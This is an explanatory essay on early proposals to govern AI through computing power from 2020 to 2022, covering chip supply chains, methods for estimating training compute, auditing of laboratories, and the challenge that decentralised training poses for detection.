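# Early proposals to govern AI through computing power, 2020 to 2022

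## Background: compute, and the people who began to write about governing it

Compute governance is the use of computing power to observe, direct or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The idea is older than the term. Between 2020 and 2022, a small group of researchers at universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI published early proposals. Between them, they proposed that laboratories measure the computing power their projects use, that chips carry security features, and that governments pay for machines for university researchers. They also proposed that the projects using the most computing power face the most scrutiny, that states control the trade in chips, and that inspectors might one day use chips to check an international agreement on AI. Some of these ideas were soon put into practice. In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial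 Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) described American export controls on AI chips, state investment in domestic computing capacity, subsidised access for researchers, and a presidential order that required companies to report their largest projects.

### Operations, training runs and chips

Researchers shorten "computing power" to "compute" and use the word for both the chips and the calculations that run on them. They count calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimal fractions. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and researchers call the total number of FLOP used to train an AI model its training compute. A computer's performance depends on more than arithmetic. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) divides computation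 into logic, memory and interconnect (the links that carry data between parts of the machine), and a weakness in any of them limits the others.

To train a model, a developer feeds examples through a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and gradually changes those values until the outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model on a new input, for instance to predict the next word of a sentence. One training run takes far more compute than one inference, but a popular model answers an enormous number of requests, and Sastry and colleagues judged that most AI compute now goes to inference.

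Both kinds of work have moved away from ordinary computer chips. The central processing unit (CPU) of a desktop machine has a few powerful cores and handles its tasks more or less in sequence. Neural networks require huge numbers of identical multiplications, most of which do not depend on one another, so a chip with many weaker cores working in parallel finishes them sooner. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers had designed to draw images, already worked this way. Google later designed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) solely for neural networks. The general term for such specialised chips is "AI accelerator".

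Saif Khan and Alexander Mann gave an economic reason as well in *AI Chips*, published in April 2020 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. From the 1960s to the 2010s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. During that period, general-purpose chips improved so fast, and sold in such volumes, that specialised designs had trouble competing. Then progress slowed while demand for AI rose. Khan and Mann estimated that AI chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs on AI work, and they equated a thousandfold advantage with 26 years of CPU improvement under Moore's law. Using old AI chips did not save money, because they used so much electricity that overall costs were at least ten times higher than with new ones.

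A single accelerator is not enough to train a large model, however. Developers connect thousands of them in data centres, which supply the power and keep the chips close enough to exchange results quickly. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, and the rest from longer training and better chips.

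### The inputs to AI, and why one of them drew attention

Compute is one of several inputs to AI. CSET summarises the usual list as the "AI triad", in which machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data. Most writers add talent, the people who devise the algorithms and run the training. The AI Now Institute's *Compute and AI* lists skilled labour as a key component alongside compute and data. Talent can matter a great deal when the other inputs hardly change. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers who developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as their predecessors.

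Compute stood out partly because people could measure it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated the training compute behind fifteen well-known systems, from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against themselves. By these estimates, the compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. A doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period. (These are the corrected figures. The first version, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) recorded a day after publication, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months for Moore's law.) Better chips explained part of the growth, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who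 found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

The method was simple enough for an outsider to repeat. Where a published paper described the network in sufficient detail, OpenAI's analysts counted the operations directly:

training compute = (add-multiplies in one forward pass) × 2 × 3 × (number of examples) × (passes through the data)

A forward pass is one trip of an example through the network. The formula multiplies by 2 because an add-multiply contains two operations, and by 3 because learning from an example takes about three times as much computation as processing it. For ResNet, an image-recognition network, the calculation is 11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million images × 128 passes through the dataset, or about 10^19 operations. Where a paper gave too little detail for this method, the analysts multiplied the number of GPUs by their rated speed, the training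 time, and a guess at the fraction of that speed the developers had used, usually a third. They could check the two methods against each other on AlexNet. Its developers had trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, which gives roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, and the direct count was within ten per cent of that.

OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, and an error of that size hardly matters in a 300,000-fold trend. The choice of systems matters more, because the analysts picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail. The trend therefore describes a small and select group. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought it would be a mistake to count on that in the short term. Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long such "astoundingly fast" growth could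 last. It did not last very long. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, later estimated a slower doubling time of about six months since the early 2010s.

The analysis mattered for policy because OpenAI also claimed that in many areas more compute led predictably to better performance. If so, a government that tracked compute would learn something about what AI systems could soon do. OpenAI drew modest conclusions, calling for early work on safety and malicious use. In a 2019 addendum, it also suggested more public funding for academic research, because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for universities.

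### Hwang on hardware as a point of control

Two months before OpenAI's analysis, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, went a good deal further in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018). He complained that reports on AI and society mentioned computing power only as what had made recent progress possible. A 2016 White House report, for example, named powerful computers as one of three causes of the breakthroughs but did not discuss them further. Hwang thought that the kind of chip, its location and its maker shaped what people could do with AI and who could do it. Sastry and colleagues credit the paper with being among the first to highlight the role of compute in governing AI, though they add that it explored that role in less detail than they do.

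Much of Hwang's argument is about where models would be trained and run. He expected training to stay in a small number of large data centres, because it needed so much power and money. Inference would spread, as cheap specialised chips let cameras, cars and phones run models themselves. This would protect privacy in some cases, since personal photographs could stay on the phone, and help surveillance in others. It would also make mistakes harder to fix once a company had sold a million devices with the model fixed in the chip. Hwang concluded that regulators might place more duties on the developer before release. The forecast about inference was only partly right. The largest models became too large to run on phones, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues described large-scale inference, like training, as work for data centres.

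Hwang also saw that compute could substitute for data. A robot can practise in a simulated world, and a game-playing system can generate its own games, so a company with enough chips can enter a field where it has collected little data. This was likely to favour firms such as Google and Facebook that already had the machines.

Hwang concluded that hardware is easier to monitor than software or data, and so offers "one tangible point of control", an idea that later writers took up. The obvious tools were export controls, trade policy and support for domestic chip industries, along with regulations and industry standards. The paper ends by contrasting this approach with most attempts to govern AI at the time, which consisted of ethical principles for companies and researchers. Hwang expected these principles to become harder to enforce as more people gained the ability to use the technology.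 But control through compute might not last either, because new methods could let machines learn from fewer examples, and a shortage of chips would itself give researchers a reason to look for such methods. Six years later, Sastry and colleagues still ranked the amount of compute among the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact.

### The 2020 report

In April 2019 Hwang was one of 35 people at a workshop in San Francisco on how outsiders could come to trust AI developers. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) grew out of that workshop and appeared a year later. It has 59 named authors and lists 30 affiliations, including OpenAI, Google, Intel, the universities of Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford, and the RAND Corporation. It is the closest thing to a common source in the early literature. Ten of its authors were among the 19 who signed the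 2024 report on compute.

Brundage and colleagues started from the weakness of ethical principles. More than 80 organisations had published some, but outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them kept to their principles. The paper compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind it, and a manufacturer's publicity about safety would not be enough. It therefore proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to show them likely or unlikely to be true. "No employee can read the data you send to this translation system" could be such a claim if somebody had a way to check it, but "We care about privacy" is too vague. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to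 give developers a reason to behave well.

Most of the report describes ten mechanisms for producing or testing evidence. The institutional mechanisms are third-party auditing (in which independent examiners see a developer's confidential information), red team exercises (in which people act as attackers to find weak points), bounties for finding bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about AI incidents. The software mechanisms are audit trails (records of how developers built and used a system), interpretability (methods for understanding why a model behaves as it does) and privacy-preserving machine learning. The hardware mechanisms are secure hardware for machine learning, high-precision compute measurement, and compute support for academia. The report treated hardware as a source of evidence about what developers were doing, and hardware became the centre of a separate programme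 only later.

The authors acknowledged that the report had no formal peer review, although outside reviewers commented on parts of it. The five corresponding authors took responsibility for the text, and the other authors did not necessarily endorse every part. They also acknowledged that the workshop had too few women, people of colour and participants from other parts of the world. They narrowed their subject from trust in general to verifiable claims partly because reviewers thought they were reaching beyond their expertise. Two of the five corresponding authors worked at OpenAI and a third had done part of the work there, so a company whose claims needed checking had a large role in designing the checks. In *Improving verifiability*, its announcement of the report, OpenAI said it would look to adopt several of the mechanisms but did not name them.

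Miles Brundage, the report's first-named author, has since made auditing, the first item on the list, his main cause. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that presses for outside audits of the leading laboratories, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he described its purpose as working out how to make such audits "effective and universal". This suggests that, nearly six years after the report, they were still far from being either.

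Four research centres recur in the history of the compute proposals. The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It became an independent non-profit in 2021 and published much of the later work on compute. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, two of the 2020 report's corresponding authors, worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival. CSET in Washington wrote mainly for American officials and concentrated on the chip industry and national security. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) led the campaign for a national research cloud, a publicly funded service to give academic researchers computing power and data.

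## Why compute looked easier to govern than data, ideas or talent

Hwang had already called hardware easier to monitor than software or data. Brundage and colleagues made a similar remark two years later, in an appendix on arms control. They wrote that hardware is "uniquely governable, at least in principle" among the inputs to AI, because a chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second and has to be made from physical materials. Ideas and datasets have no such limits, since anyone who has one can copy it. The ten mechanisms in the body of their report did not depend on this remark. In 2021 Markus Anderljung, a GovAI researcher who had co-written the report, and Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, developed the remark into an argument with testable premises.

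### The argument as it stood in 2021

On 3 June 2021 GovAI offered junior researchers a list of fifteen topics to work on, *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021). The topics ranged from Cold War nuclear strategy to mind-reading technology, and Anderljung wrote the entry on compute.

He opens with a short argument for governing AI through compute. Powerful AI systems in the near future will probably need massive amounts of compute, especially if the scaling hypothesis holds, the idea that networks keep gaining abilities as developers make them larger and train them for longer. Machines on that scale take up space and use a lot of energy, so outsiders can detect them. A small number of companies make the chips, so a government could monitor or control the supply at a few points. Talent, ideas and data are harder to see and come from many more places, so compute looks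 like the better place to intervene.

As support, Anderljung cited CSET's work on the chip supply chain, an unpublished paper by Shahar Avin and a forthcoming one by Miles Brundage, so readers in 2021 could check only some of these sources. When Anderljung and Carlier announced the list, they warned that the ideas were not necessarily original and that each represented only its author's views.

Detecting compute also doesn't by itself let a regulator control it. A regulator who can see a data centre still has to learn what the owner does with it, and needs some means of stopping them. Anderljung wrote that the usefulness of compute "depends crucially" on how easily someone can monitor and restrict its use, and he left the matter as a question for research. He also wrote that even good compute governance would probably not be enough if a small amount of compute were enough to do a lot of harm,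 if people could spread their computing so widely that nobody could trace it, or if most of the harm came from governments that had their own supply of compute. Each case contradicts one premise of the argument, so the list can also be used to test it.

Heim took up the argument in October 2021, in the third part of *Transformative AI and Compute*, his series of forum posts. He credited Anderljung and Carlier and filled in some of the engineering. Supercomputer centres the size of a football field were normal, and they needed a great deal of water for cooling as well as energy. To this he added the concentration of the cloud, the business of renting out computers over the internet. Amazon, Google and a few others dominated it, and Google offered its TPUs only as a service, so a customer could use one but could not buy it and take it away. Brundage and colleagues had made much the same point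 in 2020. They called cloud companies a promising place to intervene because each one serves many customers, and they cited a forecast by the network company Cisco that the cloud would handle 94 per cent of data-centre workloads by 2021. (The forecast covered computing in general and did not separate out AI.)

Heim gave another reason for interest in compute. Judging from his reading and conversations, people in AI governance seemed to agree that they wanted to use it to restrict the access of less cautious developers. He found no clear agreement about intermediate goals in other parts of the field. He did not claim that anyone had settled on particular policies, and he did not say how many people he had talked to.

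He said he had spent roughly 300 hours on the research and writing, under a Stanford programme on existential risks, to test whether the subject suited him. He labelled the result somewhere between exploratory and his best guess, and did not claim that his lists were complete. He trusted his judgement of hardware engineering more than his reading of what the trends meant for AI. Later writers cited the series as a founding text of the subject, giving it more weight than such exploratory work usually receives.

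### How the idea got its name

The phrase "compute governance" does not appear in the main text of the 2020 report, which uses "hardware mechanisms" instead. Anderljung's June 2021 entry is headed "Compute Governance ideas" but does not define the phrase. He used it broadly, to cover public funds to give academics computing power, the duties of cloud companies, and China's access to advanced chips.

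Four months later Heim presented compute governance as a subfield of AI governance. In *Compute governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kirchner (2022) also called it a subfield, citing Heim and the GovAI list, and defined it as concerned with controlling access to computational resources. By June 2023 Heim was researching the subject at GovAI, and Wiblin and Harris (2023) used the term in the title of a long podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Asterisk's *How we can regulate AI* introduced compute governance to general readers as the regulation of how people use large collections of chips.

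In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* returned to the broad sense. GovAI's summary of that report, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, defines compute governance as "using compute as a lever to pursue AI policy goals". A government that buys computing time for universities practises compute governance in this sense, but hardly in Kirchner's. The narrower sense also remained in use. AISafety.info's *What is compute governance* describes a type of AI governance that focuses on controlling access to hardware, and found few policies of that kind in place as of November 2024.

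### The four traits of 2024

In a 2024 report, Sastry and colleagues listed four properties that make compute governable: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They then rated the other inputs to AI on the same properties.

| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
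| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Of the properties that Sastry and colleagues listed in 2024, only excludability was new. Anderljung had listed detectability and concentration in 2021. Quantifiability goes back to the 2020 appendix, which referred to a finite and known number of operations per second, and Heim had used the word in his conclusion, writing that compute offered a "unique quantifiability" compared with data and algorithms. In 2021 Anderljung had treated the power to restrict compute as an open question on which everything else depended, whereas Sastry and colleagues counted it among the properties of the hardware.

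In economics, a good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Chips are both. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it from the network or the power supply. Hackers can break in, but the owner can remove them once somebody notices. While one customer's calculation occupies the chip, nobody else can use that capacity. A published algorithm has neither property, since anyone can download a paper, copy it at almost no cost and pass it on even after the original host has deleted it. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, a method of encryption.

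Talent is hard to govern for other reasons. Nobody has a good measure of it, because citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers, and Sastry and colleagues think that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit what a state may do to direct people's work. Chips are easier to measure. An inspector can count them, and each type has a known speed, memory and capacity for exchanging data with neighbouring chips. But the inspector cannot tell from this how many operations went into a particular model, and in 2021 Heim complained that developers rarely published a model's total compute or its cost.

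The ratings in the table are judgements that summarise these arguments, not measurements. They also come from an interested group. Several people who worked at OpenAI co-wrote the report, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged in their summary that readers would naturally suspect a bias towards AI developers, and called that suspicion healthy. Careful critics and supporters still seem to accept one part of the comparison with data and algorithms, that physical goods are harder to copy than information. It is less clear whether controlling those goods gives control over AI.

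### Whether advanced AI needs so much compute

The visibility of large data centres would not matter if developers could build the most powerful systems with little compute. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues noted that experts disagreed about the importance of compute, citing two essays from 2019. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued that general methods which exploit more computation work best in the long run, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had replied that human ingenuity still accounted for much of the progress.

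Events over the next few years mostly supported Sutton's view. Heim and colleagues estimated that the training compute of leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Access to compute also determined who could follow the leaders. According to Sastry and colleagues, the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had large grants from somebody who did. Sastry and colleagues looked only at deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, and acknowledged that this biased their analysis towards the conclusion that compute is important.

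A more serious difficulty is that researchers keep finding better algorithms, which lower the number of operations a given ability requires. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^25 operations today and the requirement halves every year. After ten years it would take about 10^22, a thousandth as many. Many more people could then afford it, and a rule written for projects of 10^25 operations would not cover them.

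Heim and colleagues answered by separating absolute from relative capability. Better algorithms make any fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, but they also let the richest developers build a better model for the same money. As long as extra compute keeps improving models, a small number of companies will probably build the most capable systems, and a government can watch those companies. This is a good answer if the danger comes from whichever model is the most advanced, but it doesn't address a danger that begins at a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reach every year whatever the leading companies do.

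Some systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperformed people at its task after training that used fewer than 10^23 operations, which Heim and colleagues put at two orders of magnitude below models like GPT-4. A specialised model trained with similar compute could be dangerous in another field, but a compute limit low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. Heim and colleagues conceded the first of Anderljung's cases by concluding that compute governance suits risks from a small number of compute-intensive models.

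In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Heim treated the approach as a way to gain time. The hosts thought there might be only a decade or two before people could train dangerous models on a home computer, and that a government would then have to watch more or less everyone. Heim hoped that the institutions with the most compute would by then have better models to defend against misuse, but he called this speculation. In 2021, when a reader of his series questioned his prediction that public research groups would have to spend far more on compute, Heim had replied that he would change his mind if algorithmic innovation turned out to be the stronger driver of progress.

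### Kirchner on ordinary processors

Even if advanced AI needs many calculations, it might not need special chips to do them. Proposals to monitor or restrict AI accelerators are based on the assumption that developers will keep using them. On 26 March 2022 Kirchner asked what would follow if developers could instead use commodity hardware, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers and servers.

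He started from SLIDE, a method that a group around the computer scientist Anshumali Shrivastava had published in 2019, and ran no experiments of his own. For any one input, many units in a neural network produce no output, but a GPU calculates them all because it is poor at picking out which ones to skip. SLIDE uses locality-sensitive hashing, a search technique that sorts similar items into the same group. It looks up the units that are likely to respond to an input and calculates only those. A CPU handles this selective work well.

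On a product-recommendation task with data from Amazon, the group trained a network 3.5 times as fast on a 44-core CPU as on an Nvidia Tesla V100, a GPU for data centres. With researchers at Intel, the group later raised the advantage to as much as seven times. A company that Shrivastava co-founded reported training a model with 1.6 billion adjustable values on CPUs alone.

Kirchner first took these results at face value. He estimated that a sevenfold speed-up in training would bring advanced AI forward by at least six or seven years. Existing supercomputers built from general-purpose processors would become useful for AI. If the software carried over, the Japanese machine Fugaku could repeat the training of AlphaGo Zero in under a week. Compute would also become harder to control, because buyers who could not get AI chips could buy general-purpose processors second-hand, and that second-hand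 market is much larger than the one for AI chips.

Kirchner concluded that CPUs probably would not make a comeback, for several reasons. Almost nobody had adopted SLIDE, whereas the transformer had spread through most of AI within three years. SLIDE works only where few units respond to each input, which is not true of every kind of network, and nobody knew whether it would work on very large systems. The test had also compared one of the best CPUs with a middling GPU, and the CPU set-up was no cheaper.

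Readers' replies pushed Kirchner further in that direction. One pointed out that recommendation models are unusually sparse networks, close to the worst case for a GPU, yet the largest still relied on specialised chips. Kirchner agreed that SLIDE was "probably a dud". Another reader argued more generally that if selective calculation turned out to be the best method, engineers would design a chip for it that would beat the CPU. On this view, developers would use ordinary processors for advanced AI only if the new method needed little compute or there had been no time to design anything better.

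The objection seems right about performance, and in 2024 Sastry and colleagues still described training advanced models as requiring tens of thousands of AI chips. But a developer whom a government has cut off from those chips may accept a slower machine if the alternative is none. Kirchner's advice that anyone designing hardware controls should keep watching both algorithms and chip designs does not depend on SLIDE.

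### Whether the supply stays concentrated

A few companies dominated the supply of advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues reported that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, held about 90 per cent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung the rest. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design. New competitors cannot enter quickly, because the ultraviolet machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

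Anderljung observed in 2021 that the hardware market is more concentrated than the cloud market, but that cloud companies can see and control more of what their customers do. The developers who use the most compute often own their machines, so a rule that applied only to cloud companies would not cover them.

Concentration depends on the market at a particular time, unlike the size of a data centre or the physical nature of a chip. Sastry and colleagues accepted that it could change, and mentioned that manufacturers might make advanced chips without the ultraviolet machines, though much less efficiently. Governments that exploit this concentration can also speed up the change. Anderljung feared that American officials would find it hard not to overuse their hold on chips and would push China to invest heavily in its own industry. A state that succeeded in building one would be the self-sufficient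 government on his list, and others' supply controls would no longer affect it.

### Whether a large project can be hidden

Compute looked detectable because large amounts of it need a lot of electricity and large buildings. Sastry and colleagues took the example of an Amazon supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each system of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the supercomputer would draw about 25 megawatts before cooling and storage. The largest data centres draw more than 100 megawatts, and by one estimate there were only around 140 of that size in 2023. They can cost billions of dollars, and their owners have to apply for permits and a supply of power.

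An owner might still hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way. The greater problem is finding out which of the work in a data centre is AI, since most data centres do many kinds. Heim explained in 2023 that cloud companies deliberately avoid knowing what their customers are doing. Netflix rents computers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, because it trusts that Amazon cannot look at its work. But cloud companies do know, for billing, how many chips a customer used and for how many hours. Heim thought this information would help a great deal, because he estimated that fewer than a hundred organisations in the world, and probably fewer than thirty, were using more than a thousand chips for months at a time.

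The case for governing compute assumes that a large training run happens in one place. Developers have had a technical reason to keep it there. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own share of the examples, and the chips must combine their results before any of them can take the next step. This happens an enormous number of times, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. But low-communication methods let each group of chips take many steps between exchanges, so ordinary long-distance links may be good enough.

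*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that policy discussions often confuse the two kinds of training. In distributed training, a developer spreads one run across several clusters of chips. In decentralised training, a community of volunteers or small operators contributes the machines. Kryś and colleagues expect both to make training harder to detect and shut down, and to make it easier for developers to split up a project to stay below a legal limit. They also see benefits, including less concentration of power and training on private data that its owners would not otherwise share.

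*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) briefly noted that decentralised training might undermine detectability if it became more practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of centralised training "increasingly fragile" and cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips. If the trend continues, according to the paper, the largest training runs could become harder to detect within a decade. It also quotes a critic, Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks that nobody could govern it without total control over the world's computers.

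Mueller's objection is strongest against a plan to govern computing in general, which few proponents want. Heim and colleagues would leave small-scale computing alone and concentrate on the large facilities behind the most advanced models. Their position holds as long as those models need such facilities, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats the view that it is unclear how far low-communication training can keep up with the frontier. Some engineers are trying to help it keep up. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) cites the four traits from 2024 as the reason compute governance is powerful, then presents its method as a direct attack on that bottleneck. The method would break training into pieces small enough for consumer machines, so networks of small operators could build capable models together.

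Dispersed training would weaken the argument more if it used thousands of privately owned machines than if it used several data centres. A company that divides a run among five data centres still needs roughly as many chips and as much electricity as before, and each site may be large and visible. Inspectors can no longer see the whole project, but the chips still have to come from the same few manufacturers, which helps to explain why Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant. With privately owned machines, which are the untraceable computing on Anderljung's 2021 list, the hardware is already in people's homes and offices and no single building draws much power.

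## Measuring and reporting how much compute a project used

Counting chips does not show how many operations were used to make any one model, and in 2020 even developers who wanted to publish that number had no agreed way to calculate it. Research papers often stated the compute behind a result so that others could compare or repeat the work, but teams counted it differently. In "High-Precision Compute Measurement", section 4.2 of their report, Brundage and colleagues argued that the lack of a standard made voluntary reports less useful and made it hard for outsiders to check claims about a project's resources.

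### A trial on one project

They recommended that one or more AI laboratories estimate the compute involved in a single project in great detail, then report on whether others could adopt the method. They called this "comprehensive" accounting, meaning that the laboratory would count as much of the relevant compute as it feasibly could, and more precisely than existing papers did. The count would presumably include the earlier runs in which developers often train a system several times to choose settings such as the number of layers. Sevilla and colleagues later found that papers frequently leave those runs out.

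Brundage and colleagues wanted comparable figures mainly for oversight, though other researchers would also find them useful. An auditor might notice that an organisation had more computing power than it had reported using on a project, and ask what the rest was for. Employees could also better hold their employer to its promises if they knew how it divided its machines and staff between purposes.

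They did "not advocate for requiring uniformly comprehensive compute reporting." Such accounting costs money, and nobody had settled what would count as success. The results might be meaningful only to experts, or the method might work only for projects with a simple history. Heim took a firmer position a year later. He wanted researchers to disclose their compute, ideally as a condition of publication, and he wanted better tools to make recording it less of a burden.

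The caution was reasonable because nobody had tried the method. But a voluntary scheme gives an auditor the least information about the laboratories with something to hide. Brundage and colleagues did see one reason to think a standard could spread: the few companies running the largest data centres could apply it to much of AI development.

### What belongs in the total

Compute is hard to measure partly because the unit, the FLOP, doesn't account for numerical precision. A computer stores a decimal number in a fixed number of bits, such as 8, 16, 32 or 64, and using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact. Developers mix these formats within one training run, which is called mixed precision. An 8-bit multiplication and a 64-bit multiplication each count as one FLOP, though they place very different demands on the hardware, so two projects with the same total may have needed quite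 different machines.

Readers can infer little about the machines behind a total in FLOP unless the developer also states the number format. Newer chips have made this problem worse. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of the compute behind commercial models, discussed it in a reply on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). By his figures, older chips usually work twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, but Nvidia's Rubin chips work 4.4 times as fast.

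A project may run on several types of chip, and an hour on one type is not equivalent to an hour on another. Converting between them by rated arithmetic speed leaves out differences in memory and in the links between chips.

Better instruments cannot settle how to count the compute behind a pretrained model. Many developers adapt a model that somebody else trained. The extra training may take little compute, while most of the ability comes from the original run. If ten projects adapt the same model and each counts the original run in full, their combined total includes it ten times. If none counts it, ten capable systems appear to have used almost no compute. Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, and so benefit from compute counted under someone else's project. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for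 AI Benchmarks*, left distilled models out when they compared ability with training compute.

### Estimating from the model or from the machines

When a developer publishes no total, an outsider can estimate one in two ways. For a language model, the easier way uses the model's size and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

An analyst can estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Parameters are the network's adjustable values, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the 2 × 3 of OpenAI's 2018 formula, because each parameter takes part in about one add-multiply per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. For some newer networks, which send each token through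 only part of the model, the analyst must count only the parameters that are active for a given token.

The other way is OpenAI's fallback of 2018, which starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is always below 1 because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. When Sevilla and colleagues applied both methods to a few papers, the estimates differed by up to a factor of two.

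That is a good result for projects whose developers published the necessary details, but for commercial models the inputs are often guesses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Nesov's estimate was among those that had to be lowered. Anthropic had published none of the quantities that went into it. Nesov had assumed that models in the Claude Opus 4 series had about 650 billion active parameters and that Anthropic trained them on 120 tokens for each, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations by the first formula. After the disclosure, Nesov changed the assumed number format from 8 to 16 bits and suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each,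 which gives about 7 × 10^25, a quarter of the earlier estimate.

### The auditor's subtraction

An auditor inside the company would have better information. The following numbers are invented, but they show how the check that Brundage and colleagues had in mind might work. A laboratory has 1,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second, and says it used them for 30 days on one project. The auditor assumes 30 per cent utilisation:

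1,000 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 2.592 million seconds ≈ 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP

The laboratory reports that the project took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That leaves about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than a third of the capacity, unexplained, and the auditor might suspect a second project. But this suspicion depends almost entirely on the utilisation rate the auditor assumed. If the chips ran at 20 per cent utilisation, they performed only 6.5 × 10^22 operations, and the gap nearly disappears.

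The auditor can work backwards from the laboratory's report to the utilisation it implies, which here is about 18.5 per cent. If the same engineers usually reach 30 per cent, they should explain the difference. There are many innocent explanations, such as a run that crashed and had to start again, but a dishonest laboratory could give the same ones. It might also rent chips elsewhere and leave them off the list, in which case the subtraction would not reveal a gap. Records from the cloud company would help the auditor detect this, as would chips that sign reports of their own activity.

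The method also works less well as companies grow. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated from this that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, and reports of its spending on cloud computing led to a broadly similar figure. If an H100 has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 30 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days. A project of that size would use about 0.6 per cent of the company's computing capacity for a year, which is too little for an auditor to detect by subtracting one rough total from another.

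### From single projects to whole companies

It is unclear whether any laboratory ran the single-project trial as Brundage and colleagues described it. By late 2026, the most detailed proposals concerned all of a company's compute.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the type of workload, its user, the model involved, the kind of chip and the number of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). The company would then add up the entries, weighted by type of chip, and publish the share of compute that went to making models more capable. In one of their illustrations, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent when a company agrees to slow down.

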